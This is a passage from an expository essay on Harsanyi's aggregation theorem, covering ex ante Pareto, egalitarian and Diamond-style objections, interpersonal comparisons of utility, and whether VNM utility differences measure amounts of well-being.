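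Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this for two people, Ann and Bob, sharing fruit, but the proof also works for years of life. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the utilities derived from the woman's answers: 0 for immediate death, 0.7 for 20 more years and 1 for 40. The outcome (20, 0) is the one in which Ann gets 20 years and Bob dies immediately. Let V be the overall utility scale, with V(0, 0) = 0 and V(40, 40) = 1.

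1. Consider two ways of using a coin. The linked gamble gives (20, 20) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The split gamble gives (20, 0) on heads and (0, 20) on tails. Both gambles give Ann an even chance of 20 years, and both give Bob the same. They are therefore equally good for each person, and by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall.
2. For Ann, 20 years are exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of 40 years. If Bob dies in any case, ex ante Pareto implies that (20, 0) is as good overall as a 0.7 chance of (40, 0) with (0, 0) otherwise. Let a stand for V(40, 0). Then V(20, 0) = 0.7a.
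3. The same reasoning for Bob gives V(0, 20) = 0.7b, where b stands for V(0, 40).
4. The overall ranking satisfies the axioms, so equally good gambles have equal expected utility. For the linked and split gambles this means 0.5 × V(20, 20) = 0.5 × 0.7a + 0.5 × 0.7b, and so V(20, 20) = 0.7a + 0.7b.

The argument doesn't depend on the number 20. In general, the overall utility of an outcome is *a* times Ann's utility plus *b* times Bob's. The sum comes from probability theory, since the expected utility of the split gamble was already a sum over heads and tails. Ex ante Pareto then lets us replace a gamble that gives one benefit on heads and the other on tails with a gamble that gives both benefits on the same side of the coin.

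If the weights are equal, we can just add the utilities. An outcome where each person gets 20 years has a total of 1.4, and an outcome where one person gets 40 years and the other gets none has a total of 1. Both outcomes contain 40 years of life, but the equal division is better because each person's utility rises more over the first 20 years than over the next 20. The theorem doesn't imply that equality is better in itself. If both people had a utility of 0.5 for 20 years, the two outcomes would tie.

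The three premises allow unequal weights, which can reverse the result. Since V(40, 40) = 1, the weights a and b add up to 1, so V(20, 20) is 0.7 whatever the weights are. But V(40, 0) equals a, so if Ann's weight were 0.8, it would be better to give her all 40 years and let Bob die.

The proof also assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi relied on this from the start but didn't state it until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider it harmless, because ethics can deal with situations that are merely possible.

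### Where the ethics comes in

One can defend the axioms for a single person as requirements of rationality, but ex ante Pareto is an ethical claim, because it makes overall goodness depend only on how good things are for individuals. Harsanyi liked that it left no room for "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". Anyone who agrees with Moore that a beautiful world is better than an ugly one, even if nobody ever sees either, has to reject it.

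Egalitarians have a different reason to object. The linked gamble always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off, while the split gamble always leaves one dead and the other alive. Someone who cares about equality may therefore prefer the linked gamble, but ex ante Pareto doesn't allow this, because each person's chances are the same in both.

Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, give a sharper case. A coin determines who gets which utility.

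| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility for each | Sum of square roots, either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prospect M | Ann 9, Bob 81 | Ann 81, Bob 9 | 45 | 12 |
| Prospect N | Ann 25, Bob 64 | Ann 64, Bob 25 | 44.5 | 13 |

Adding square roots is a simple way to give more weight to gains for the worse off. By that standard, N has the better outcome whichever way the coin lands, but M is the better prospect for both Ann and Bob. A defender of ex ante Pareto can ask for whose sake anyone should choose N, since Ann and Bob would each be right to choose M for themselves. An egalitarian can answer that it is for the sake of whoever loses the toss, who would get 25 instead of 9. Both arguments have some force, and some philosophers accept the Pareto principle only for outcomes that are certain.

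The theorem doesn't include impartiality, which is a further ethical assumption. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose that 40 more years would make Ann and Bob equally well off, and that immediate death would leave them equally badly off. Then 40 more years for Ann and immediate death for Bob is as good as the reverse, so the weights are equal. But to apply this principle, we must already be able to compare Ann's well-being with Bob's. Even then, we are adding utilities, and Sen and John Weymark have objected that these may not measure well-being, though Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend the theorem's relevance to utilitarianism.

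### Tossing a coin for the drug

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying the axioms to the overall ranking. Suppose Ann and Bob will each die without the drug and would each get 20 years from it. The official can give the only dose to Ann or toss a coin for it. With equal weights, giving it to Ann, giving it to Bob and tossing the coin all have a total of 0.7, so the theorem implies that the official has no reason to toss the coin. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a "fair shake". Mark Machina later made a similar point about a mother who has one present for two children and would rather draw lots than pick a child herself.

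Harsanyi replied that the person making the overall ranking should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. As Sen pointed out, this assumes what is in dispute, because Diamond's example was meant to test whether the axioms are standards of rationality for rankings of this kind. Harsanyi also replied that an earlier lottery had determined who would be Ann and who would be Bob. If we count this "great lottery of life", everyone has had an equal chance, and a coin toss adds nothing. But Bob could fairly answer that this is no reason to refuse him a chance now. Simon Grant and colleagues argued in 2010 that lotteries over who one is and lotteries over what one gets need not obey the same axioms.

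Agreeing with Diamond is harder than it first seems. Mongin and Pivato show that the problem remains even if we replace the VNM axioms with a much weaker principle, that two prospects are equally good if their outcomes are equally good however the coin lands. Whichever way the coin lands, one person gets 20 years and the other dies. If it doesn't matter which of them lives, the toss is no better than giving the drug to Ann.

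Diamond's defenders could distinguish two outcomes for Bob, as Maurice did for his holidays. Dying after losing a fair toss may be better for Bob than dying because the official picked Ann. If so, the toss is better, and the overall ranking still satisfies the axioms. This seems the best reply, but it creates a problem for the proof, which requires that outcomes can be combined freely. Bob can't die after losing a fair toss in a situation where nobody tosses a coin. This isn't even a mere possibility, so Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's defence of free combination doesn't cover it.

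### When people disagree about the odds

So far, everyone has used the same probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, as they are in roulette. In Savage's version of decision theory, a person's preferences determine her probabilities as well as her utilities, so the theory also applies to horse races, where people disagree about the odds. The theorem does not extend to Savage's version, and Mongin and Pivato regard this as a more serious problem than the dispute about whether utilities measure well-being.

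Suppose Ann, Bob and the overall ranking all satisfy Savage's axioms, ex ante Pareto holds, and there is at least one pair of prospects that Ann and Bob rank the same way. Then, if Ann and Bob have different utility functions, they must assign the same probability to every event. People often differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, so the premises can't all be true in general.

Suppose Ann thinks the probability of rain is 0.6, Bob thinks it is 0.4, and their weights are equal. Adding their expected utilities gives a weight of 0.6 to what Ann gets if it rains and 0.4 to what Bob gets, and the reverse if it stays dry. A division of goods that favours Ann might be better in the rain and worse in dry weather, even if the weather makes no difference to how much either of them benefits. Savage's axioms rule this out, because they require outcomes to have the same ranking in every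 state of the world. Giving up his version of the independence axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the impossibility also follows from weaker assumptions.

The most natural premise to give up here is ex ante Pareto. Suppose Ann and Bob can make a bet in which she gains 20 units of utility if it rains and loses 25 if it doesn't, with the opposite results for him. Ann gives rain a probability of 0.6, so she expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2. Bob gives it a probability of 0.4, so he also expects to gain 2. Ex ante Pareto therefore implies that the bet is better than no bet, even though it is certain to lower the sum of their utilities by 5. They agree to the bet only because each expects the other to lose, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity.

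Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the principle only to prospects that depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees about. The overall ranking then adds up people's utilities for outcomes and averages their probabilities. The restriction excludes the bet, but Mongin and Pivato describe a case it doesn't handle. There are three possible states, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Ann learns that the third state is not the actual one, and Bob learns that the first is not. Each now thinks there is about a 96% chance that the middle state isn't actual either. A prospect that pays 100 except in the middle state looks excellent to both of them. They agree on the probability that it will pay, so the restricted principle applies and implies that they should choose it. But their combined information rules out both the first and third states, so the middle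 state must be the actual one and the prospect will pay nothing.

It may be better to stop relying on people's own beliefs. If what is better for Ann depends on the probabilities that the evidence supports, the same probabilities apply to her good and to Bob's, and Harsanyi's original theorem is enough. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk can take this view because their version is about betterness. But the sum then no longer represents people's actual preferences about risky prospects, and someone has to determine what the evidence supports.

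### Taking someone else's place

Whoever's odds we use, the weights remain a problem, because each person's utility scale has its own unit. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by 10 and divide her weight by 10, the overall ranking stays the same. So saying that two people have equal weights means nothing until we have fixed the units of their scales. That is why the two patients' utilities for 20 years, 0.7 and 0.5, couldn't show which of them would benefit more from the drug.

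In 1953 Harsanyi had offered a way to relate the scales. He imagined an impartial observer who must choose between prospects as if she had an equal chance of taking anyone's place. Taking the woman's place means having her tastes and personality as well as her circumstances. When the observer compares prospects for the same person, she must follow that person's own ranking, which Harsanyi called the principle of acceptance. If the observer also satisfies the VNM axioms, her utility for having the woman's 20 years lies 0.7 of the way from her utility for the woman's immediate death to her utility for the woman's 40 years. Her utility for an equal chance of each person's place is the average of her utilities for the individual places, so the overall ranking again comes from adding utilities.

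Suppose the observer gives immediate death a utility of 0 in either patient's place. She gives the man's 40 years a utility of 1, but the woman's only 0.6, because the woman would be in poor health. The man's 20 years then have a utility of 0.5 and the woman's have 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the official should give the drug to the man, even though the woman's gain was larger on the patients' own scales. The result depends on the observer's 0.6, which neither patient's answers could have provided.

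Rawls objected that not knowing who one will be is no reason to treat every possibility as equally likely. Prasanta Pattanaik noticed that the observer uses her own attitude to risk, so different observers could reach different rankings. But the main difficulty is explaining where a number such as 0.6 comes from.

It represents what economists call an extended preference, which ranks being one person in certain circumstances against being another person in other circumstances. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, argue that such preferences make sense even though nobody could be identical to someone else. John can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, just as a sick man can prefer being well when nothing will cure him. They compare John's preference to the delusion of a madman who thinks he is Hume. The delusion is about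 who he himself is, and we have no trouble understanding it.

### Whether everyone has the same extended preferences

Extended preferences can establish whose life is better only if people share them to some extent. Harsanyi thought that fully informed people would agree completely. If one of them prefers a life of adventure with a taste for adventure, and another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet, something caused the difference. Harsanyi proposed including these causes in the descriptions of the lives being compared. He thought the differences would then disappear, because the same laws of psychology apply to everyone.

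Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows what is wrong with this. In one of his examples, a person's age t affects her preferences between comfort c and excitement e, which she ranks by

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

With base-10 logarithms, U for 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement is 1.4 at age 40 and 1.5 at 50. The formula represents how she ranks comfort and excitement at each age, not how she ranks ages, so the increase doesn't mean that she likes getting older. Dividing U by t/100 preserves the rankings at each age, but the result falls from 3.5 at 40 to 3 at 50. Similarly, a universal formula for how causes produce preferences would show what each person prefers, but it would not give everyone the same preferences about lives, even if the lives included those causes.

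Broome gives his own preferences as an example. He would rather be an academic with an academic's characteristics than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's, because an academic has some chance of contributing to knowledge. He knows that if he were a financial adviser he wouldn't value knowledge as he does now. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference.

Greaves and Lederman argue that we cannot combine conflicting extended preferences into a single ranking either. They discuss Olga, who values academic work above high earnings, and Neil, who values high earnings more. Suppose Olga and Neil rank four lives as follows, from best to worst.

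| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olga's ranking | Neil as an academic | Olga as an academic | Olga as a banker | Neil as a banker |
| Neil's ranking | Olga as a banker | Neil as a banker | Neil as an academic | Olga as an academic |

If what is better for people is what they prefer for themselves, then Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, and Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic. It also seems that when everyone agrees about which of two lives is better, the combined ranking should match. Both think it better to be Olga the banker than Neil the banker, and better to be Neil the academic than Olga the academic. These judgements form a circle, in which Olga the academic is better off than Olga the banker, who is better off than Neil the banker, who is better off than Neil the academic, who is better off than Olga the academic.

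The principle of acceptance would prevent the circle by requiring Olga to agree that a banking career is better for Neil. But ordinary standards of information and reasoning don't require that. Olga may think so little of a banker's values that she would want them to go unsatisfied even if she had them herself.

Greaves and Lederman consider two stricter standards of rationality that would require it, and find a problem with each. The first requires every fully informed person to rank one life at least as high as another whenever it is at least as good. If such people disagree about which of two lives is better, then neither is better and the two aren't equally good. Among millions of people, somebody will disagree about almost any pair. If even one person regarded education as a curse, that could prevent us from saying that an educated person's life is better than someone else's otherwise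 similar life without education. The second standard requires everyone's preferences to match the facts about betterness exactly. Everyone then agrees, but the standard is circular. Those facts are supposed to come from the same preferences that have to match them, so nothing independent determines either.

Broome concludes that we can compare people's well-being but need some other basis for it. A hedonist could compare how the two patients would feel over the next 20 years, and someone with a list of goods could compare their health and friendships. Both would rely on a theory of what is good for people, which the utilities were supposed to make unnecessary.

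### Giving everyone a scale from 0 to 1

A simpler way to fix the units is to give everyone's worst possible outcome a utility of 0 and everyone's best a utility of 1, and then add. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. Karni and Weymark derive its equal weights from axioms that apply to a single set of people's preferences, without asking how the overall ranking should change if those preferences were different. They also discuss the suggestion that interpersonal comparisons are just what we can infer from the choices of the person making the overall ranking. On that view, the official can't use the comparisons to decide who gets the drug, because they depend on what he decides.

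The 0-to-1 scale has some appeal as a fair procedure, since it prevents anyone from getting more influence by having stronger feelings, but it is less convincing as a measure of benefit. Suppose the worst that can happen to one person is torture and the worst that can happen to another is a dull afternoon. The scale gives both outcomes a utility of 0 and counts avoiding either as a gain of up to 1.

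Possibilities that never arise can also change the result. If 40 years is the best outcome for both patients, the woman's 20 years have a utility of 0.7 and the man's have 0.5, so she gets the drug. Suppose we then discover that she could have had a much longer life, with a utility of 1.75 on her present scale. To set her new maximum at 1, we divide all her utilities by 1.75, and her 20 years fall to 0.4. The man now gets the drug, although neither patient would gain any more or less from it than before.

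### A sum without comparisons

Philosophers have disagreed about whether Harsanyi's aggregation theorem involves comparisons between people. Broome wrote in 1987 that it assumes such comparisons are possible. Richard Jeffrey thought that they follow from the theorem, because a fair overall ranking and everyone's own ranking together fix the relative weights. Broome suggested in *Weighing goods* that to say one person's benefit counts for more than another's just means that it is better to bring it about. Nebel argues in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022) that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies comparisons.

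His explanation is that the weights have units of their own. Suppose a courier charges £2 for each kilogram of a parcel and 10p for each centimetre of its length. A parcel that weighs 3 kg and is 40 cm long costs £6 + £4 = £10. Nobody needs to know whether 3 kg is more than 40 cm, because each rate converts its measurement into pounds before they are added. If the courier weighs the parcel in grams instead, the rate becomes 0.2p per gram and the price stays the same. Harsanyi's weights can likewise convert Ann's good and Bob's good into overall goodness even if there is no fact about which of them is better off.

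This supports Harsanyi's claim that people who accept his premises must act as if they could compare different people's well-being, whether or not they can. But it helps utilitarians less than they might want. Without such comparisons, we can't state the principle that it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being, so we can't use it to make the weights equal. The official has to choose his rates in some other way. Nebel tends to think that there is some independent way of comparing people's well-being.

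Even with such comparisons, there may be no such thing as total well-being. *The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel 2023) compares well-being to temperature. Two objects at 2°C don't have a combined temperature of 4°C, because 0°C isn't the absence of temperature. We can add increases in temperature, and perhaps people's gains in well-being, but we can't add levels on a scale that fixes only the ratios of differences.

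The choice of zero hardly matters for a fixed group of people, because moving it changes the total for every outcome by the same amount. It matters when outcomes contain different numbers of people. Suppose one population has three people at level 2 and another has four people at level 1, so the totals are 6 and 4. Adding 3 to every level doesn't change how well off anyone is compared with anyone else, but the totals become 15 and 16, so the larger population now has the higher total.

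To decide between these totals, we need to know which level is zero. Philosophers' suggestions include the value of never existing and the value of a life that never gets better or worse. Nebel replies that calling a level zero doesn't make it zero. We can add lengths because laying two rods end to end produces a rod whose length is the sum of theirs, and he looks for a similar way of combining lives, such as imagining a single life that consists of two people's lives, one after the other. All the proposals he examines depend on controversial views about what is good, so he concludes that whether there is a sum of well-being depends on which theory of well-being is true.

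### A unit that everyone shares

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to find a common unit of utility using only people's preferences. They begin with a special case familiar to economists, in which an extra pound always adds exactly 1 to everyone's utility, whatever else they have. A difference of 5 on anyone's scale is then worth £5 to that person, so the pound serves as an external measure for all the scales.

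They propose using other changes in place of the pound. They consider any rule that changes a social state by a chosen number of steps, where taking no steps changes nothing, and taking two steps and then three is the same as taking five. Such a rule provides a common unit if taking t steps raises everyone's utility by t from any starting state. They call people's utilities comparable if such a unit exists. They also prove that anyone who combines comparable utilities must add them, given four conditions: the overall ranking treats everyone alike, satisfies a Pareto principle, ranks any two options only by people's utilities for those two, and uses only the differences that can be measured in the common unit.

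For preferences among lotteries, different steps lead to different rules. Suppose the prizes are £0, £50 and £100. Everyone prefers more money, and Ann's and Bob's utility scales both run from 0 for £0 to 1 for £100. £50 has a utility of 0.7 for Ann and 0.5 for Bob.

- If each step moves a fixed amount of probability from £0 to £100, it raises both utilities equally. Adding utilities in this unit gives relative utilitarianism.
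- If each step moves probability from £0 to £50, it raises Ann's utility by 0.7 for every 0.5 it adds to Bob's. To make the step count as one unit for both, we have to multiply Bob's utilities by 1.4 relative to hers. The result is a weighted sum like Harsanyi's, and other steps of this kind give other weights.
- If each step multiplies the probability of every prize except £0 by the same factor, it multiplies both utilities by that factor. The logarithms of the utilities then rise by equal amounts, so we add logarithms, which ranks lotteries in the same order as multiplying the utilities. Economists call this rule the Nash social welfare function.

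Caradonna and Raines show that if people's preferences are varied enough, every common unit leads to one of these rules or a mixture of them. This partly answers critics who think Harsanyi had no reason to add VNM utilities instead of, say, their cubes, because cubes have no common unit in such cases, while suitably scaled VNM utilities and their logarithms do.

The rules can disagree, however. If one option gives two people utilities of 1 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 each, adding favours the unequal option by 1.3 to 1.2, but multiplying favours the equal one by 0.36 to 0.3. They also disagree about Diamond's coin. Suppose giving a drug to either of two people leaves that person with a utility of 0.9 and the other with 0.1. Tossing a coin to decide who gets it gives both an expected utility of 0.5. Adding makes the toss no better than picking someone, since the total is 1 either way,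 while multiplying gives 0.25 for the toss and 0.09 for picking someone. The multiplication rule can favour the toss because its overall ranking doesn't satisfy the VNM axioms.

A common unit can exist only if, from every state, some change would be better for everyone. If the only possibilities were that Ann gets the drug or that Bob does, there would be no common unit, because every change in the odds that helped one of them would harm the other.

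Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing among several available units may require further economic or normative considerations. They don't claim that their utilities measure what anyone feels. A pound can be a common unit for a rich woman and a poor man without doing them equal good, and Greaves and Lederman criticise economists who treat it as if it did. Similarly, moving one percentage point of probability from the worst outcome to the best may reduce one person's risk of agony and another's risk of boredom, and someone still has to decide whether those two changes should count equally.

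## Whether utility differences measure amounts of good

Comparing what a change does for two people would be easier if their utilities measured how much good it does each of them. Suppose the woman's doctors check her answers again and conclude that her utilities rank every prospect by how good it is for her. Then 20 years for certain are exactly as good for her as a 0.7 chance of 40, so the first 20 years account for 0.7 of her utility scale and the next 20 for 0.3. This ranking does not by itself establish that the first 20 years would do her more than twice as much good as the next 20.

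Perhaps they would, if she is right to expect little from her eighties. On a well-being scale from 0 for immediate death to 10 for 40 more years, 20 years might then be worth 7. We can call this the unequal-years reading. But her years might all be equally good, which would make 20 of them worth 5. The gamble would then be no better than 20 certain years because running a 30% risk of losing everything is bad for her. We can call this the bad-risk reading.

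| | Utility | Well-being, unequal-years reading | Well-being, bad-risk reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate death | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 more years for certain | 0.7 | 7 | 5 |
| 40 more years for certain | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected value of the gamble | 0.7 | 7 | 7 |

On the bad-risk reading, the gamble has 2 more units of expected well-being than 20 years for certain, just enough to make up for the risk.

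Asking her about more gambles won't help, because her answers show only how her utility depends on years of life. We can split that relation into two steps, from years to well-being and from well-being to utility, and move curvature from one step to the other without changing the overall relation. Her answers would even be consistent with her later years being better than her earlier ones, if risk were bad enough.

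### Bernoulli's hypothesis and Arrow's square

According to Bernoulli's hypothesis, one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when its expected well-being is higher. If this is true, well-being is a VNM scale, so ratios of utility differences equal the ratios of the corresponding differences in well-being. For the woman the ratio is 7 to 3, so the unequal-years reading would then be correct.

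Broome names the hypothesis after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who showed in 1738 that $100 for certain can be better than an even chance of $200 or nothing, because a sensible person need not be neutral about risk to money. But Bernoulli still assumed neutrality about risk to the good that money brings. It would have been easy to drop that assumption too, but apparently nobody did for two centuries. Broome thinks this is why expected utility theory fell into disrepute among economists before von Neumann and Morgenstern revived it.

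Bernoulli's hypothesis looks implausible at first. Suppose what makes a philosopher's day good is the number of hours she spends thinking through deep problems. The hypothesis implies that an hour for certain is no better for her than an even chance of two hours or none. It also implies that everyone should risk losing all their well-being for a 51% chance of doubling it.

Arrow's remark about squaring the scale shows why the hypothesis doesn't follow from the axioms. Squaring turns the woman's 0.7 into 0.49, but we can still describe her as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers. The square root of 0.49 is 0.7, and the gamble's expected square root is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0, which is also 0.7. If the squares measured her well-being, the first 20 years would contain 49% of the good in all 40, almost exactly the same share as on the bad-risk reading.

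Arrow was especially concerned with policies whose outcomes are certain. He wrote that using VNM utilities to choose among them would let people's tastes for gambling govern the distribution of income. Suppose two patients would get equal good from every year of life, but one is more averse to risk and has a utility of 0.7 for 20 years, while the other has 0.5. An official who adds up these utilities will give the only dose of a drug to the more risk-averse patient, even though the choice involves no risk.

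One response is to treat utilities as measuring only attitudes to gambles. *Pinpointing Utility*, a blog post on how to use VNM utilities without misreading them, argues that giving every extra year of life the same utility just means that you would accept a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling your remaining lifespan and a 40% chance of death. On this view, an argument for valuing all years equally that has nothing to do with uncertainty, however good, has no place in the utility function. This is a safe rule for decision theorists, but it leaves the official without a measure of benefit.

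### Harsanyi, Sen and Weymark

The official's problem matters for ethics because Harsanyi proved that an overall ranking that meets his premises adds up people's utilities. When Ann and Bob both had the woman's utilities, that ranking put 20 years for each of them above 40 years for one and death for the other. Suppose also that Ann and Bob would be as well off as each other at any given length of life.

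On the unequal-years reading, a utilitarian would agree that the equal outcome is better, because it contains 14 units of well-being instead of 10. On the bad-risk reading, both outcomes contain 10 units, so a utilitarian would call them equally good. The theorem still implies that the equal outcome is better, because a gain of 5 units raises a person's utility more if she starts from 0 than if she starts from 5. This is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

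Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain this with a graph of utility against well-being. The theorem supports utilitarianism if the graph is a straight line, and prioritarianism if it is concave, meaning that it rises less and less steeply, as a graph of square roots does.

Harsanyi thought he had proved utilitarianism, and Amartya Sen disputed the proof for a decade. Greaves quotes their main exchanges in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Sen called VNM utilities "V-values" and agreed that overall welfare must be a sum of people's V-values if Harsanyi's premises are true. But he didn't think we have to use V-values whenever we talk about someone's welfare. He thought they were important for predicting choices under uncertainty, but that someone who says social welfare is not a simple sum of individual welfares may be using a different measure of individual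 welfare.

Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted people to act as good utilitarians but disguise it, by choosing the policy with the greatest sum of VNM utilities while refusing to call those utilities welfare. He called this a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". This doesn't answer Sen, because a prioritarian who accepts the bad-risk reading isn't disguising anything. She disagrees with utilitarians about whether the equal outcome contains more well-being.

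Sen also imagined a conversation in which one speaker asks what welfare numbers could stand for if they aren't VNM utilities. The other says that the numbers reflect his views about levels of welfare and the gaps between them. The first complains that he can't relate the numbers to observed behaviour. The second agrees and says that they come from introspection.

John Weymark stated the objection more formally in 1991. The VNM axioms concern only how prospects are ranked, so we may represent the same ranking with utilities, their squares or any other increasing function of them. If we use the squares for individuals, the formula for the overall ranking adds the square roots of those numbers. Weymark concluded that whether the formula for social welfare is a straight sum or a curved one has no meaning, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations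 of Utilitarianism* (2005), he conceded that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had pointed out. He still thought this feature gave no compelling ethical reason to treat VNM utility as a cardinal measure.

### One curve for risk and inequality

Even if Sen was right, the theorem has the surprising consequence that the same curve determines both how bad it is for a person to risk her well-being and how bad it is for well-being to be unequal. The worse the curve makes risk for one person, the worse it makes inequality between two. If 20 years had a utility of 0.5 and a well-being of 5, risk would be neither good nor bad, and the equal outcome for Ann and Bob would be exactly as good as the unequal one.

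Broome calls this remarkable because inequality raises a question of fairness and a single person's risk does not. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve use that contrast to argue against prioritarianism. A patient who risks a loss gets the chance of a gain in return, but when an official helps Ann at Bob's expense, Bob gets nothing. They conclude that we shouldn't weigh benefits the same way in both cases. Broome answers that this conclusion requires rejecting one of Harsanyi's premises, and that Otsuka and Voorhoeve don't say which. David McCarthy, by contrast, gives up the VNM axioms for the overall ranking, and Wlodek Rabinowicz gives up ex ante Pareto. Each develops a version of prioritarianism on that basis.

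The link between risk and inequality also gives Harsanyi a better argument than the one he used. Broome starts by asking what it means for one quantity of well-being to be greater than another. A plausible answer is that the greater quantity counts for more when we weigh the two against each other. An even chance of 40 years or death has a utility of 0.5 for the woman, so it is worse for her than 20 certain years. Compared with those 20 years, the gamble gives her an equal chance of gaining 20 more or losing the 20 she has. Since the gamble is worse overall, the possible loss counts for more than the possible gain. We might therefore say that the first 20 years contain more good than the next 20.

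Broome admits that this argument is weak by itself, since the gamble might be worse only because risk is bad. But the theorem applies the same utility differences to cases without risk. Suppose an official can either give Ann and Bob 20 years each or let Ann die and give Bob 40. The theorem compares the utility of Ann's first 20 years, 0.7, with that of Bob's second 20, 0.3. So the first 20 years outweigh the next 20 both when one person gambles and when an official chooses between two people. Broome thinks this makes it much more plausible that utility differences are amounts of good.

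*Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (Broome 1992) adds a third kind of weighing, between different times in one life. If the good of a life is an aggregate of the good it contains at each time, utilities also determine how good at one time weighs against good at another. This makes the bad-risk reading harder to maintain. If all the woman's years are equally good and count equally, adding them up gives 20 years half the utility of 40, but her utility for 20 years is 0.7. Someone who holds that her years are equally good must therefore deny that a life's value is a simple sum. That isn't absurd, because many people think the shape of a life matters, but it is an extra commitment.

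A prioritarian can reply that how much a benefit counts may depend on more than its size. A nurse who sees the sickest patient first need not think that this patient will benefit most. On the prioritarian's view, Ann's first 20 years outweigh Bob's next 20 because Ann would otherwise be so much worse off. I think this reply is coherent, but it requires a way to measure the size of a benefit independently of how much it counts. Broome concludes that prioritarians must provide such a measure.

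Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer another indirect argument for Bernoulli's hypothesis. Given Harsanyi's premises, if it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being, utility must depend on well-being in the same way for everyone. So it can't be right for Ann to be bold about risks to her well-being and for Bob to be cautious about risks to his. This is hard to believe, but if a single attitude to risk must be correct for everybody, neutrality seems the least arbitrary. A prioritarian who rejects neutrality would have to explain why the correct curve is the square root and not, for example, the cube root. This argument may persuade someone who has no view about risk, but anyone who finds double-or-quits plainly foolish has a reason to prefer some curve to neutrality, even if she can't say exactly which.

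### Twice as big

Greaves thinks Sen and Weymark asked Harsanyi for something that didn't exist. Suppose a team has to move cubic boxes through doorways of different sizes, and one member asks, "If my box is twice as big as yours, do I need a doorway twice as wide?" Everyone can tell which box is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, so the question has no answer until someone picks a meaning. The answer is yes only if they pick side length.

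Greaves argues that "well-being" probably had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory. Utilitarians such as Bentham and Mill could say that one life was better for a person than another, and they spoke of amounts, but their usage didn't settle exactly which amounts they meant. If so, there was no precise doctrine of utilitarianism for Harsanyi to prove or fail to prove, and he was free to stipulate that differences in well-being are differences in VNM utility. He could then show that utilitarianism, in that sense, follows from his premises, at least if unequal weights are allowed.

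Physicists have done something similar. Newton's followers held that mass doesn't change with velocity and that momentum is mass times velocity. According to special relativity, no quantity has both properties. Rest mass doesn't change with velocity, while relativistic mass is the quantity that gives momentum when multiplied by velocity. Textbook writers simply say which of the two they will call "mass", and nobody accuses them of changing the subject. But a stipulation has to respect what people already meant. Greaves notes that a government couldn't end poverty by redefining "the eradication of poverty" as owning a powerful particle accelerator.

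Greaves gives a reason to think that Harsanyi's does. VNM utilities come from rankings of prospects by how good they are, so a utility difference must reflect in some reasonable way how much a change matters. A scale based on brain chemistry need not, since doubling the concentration of a hormone might take someone from misery to contentment, while doubling it again makes hardly any difference. Greaves concedes that the scale must also agree with platitudes, such as that $100 does more for a person when they are poor than when they are comfortable. But this platitude is too vague to decide between 5 and 7 for the woman's 20 years.

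Stipulating what counts as an amount of good doesn't give us a new moral reason to prefer one outcome to another. Defining "twice as big" by side length doesn't change which boxes fit through which doors. Likewise, Harsanyi's premises rank 20 years each for Ann and Bob above 40 years for one of them, whatever we call the woman's 0.7. An official who accepts the premises can rely on that ranking. But she can't give as a further reason that the equal outcome contains more well-being, because on Harsanyi's stipulation this only restates the ranking.

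The stipulation could also mislead people. If told that the equal outcome contains 40% more well-being, most would imagine more happiness or more of what makes life worthwhile, but on the bad-risk reading there is no more of either. A writer who adopts Harsanyi's measure should therefore say so each time it matters. Hedonists who believe that pleasure comes in definite amounts can also reject Greaves's premise, because for them the woman's 20 years contain a definite share of the pleasure in 40 years, and whether that share is 0.7 is a factual question.

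### Starting from a utilitarian

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to meet Sen's objection on his own terms. Sen had complained that Harsanyi offered no independent concept of individual utility for social welfare to be the sum of. They supply one by imagining a classical utilitarian who already knows everyone's well-being and ranks certain outcomes by its total. They then assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to gambles while obeying the VNM axioms and ex ante Pareto. For two people, the argument runs as follows:

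1. Because the utilitarian ranks certain outcomes by total well-being, overall utility depends only on that total.
2. By Harsanyi's theorem, overall utility is also the sum of a part that depends on Ann's well-being and a part that depends on Bob's.
3. So raising Ann from 4 to 5 adds the same amount to overall utility wherever Bob is. If he is at 0, the total rises from 4 to 5. If he is at 6, it rises from 10 to 11.
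4. Both steps in the total must therefore add the same amount, and the same is true of any other two steps of equal size. The graph of overall utility against total well-being is a straight line.
5. It follows that each person's utility is also a straight-line function of that person's well-being, so utility differences measure amounts of good.

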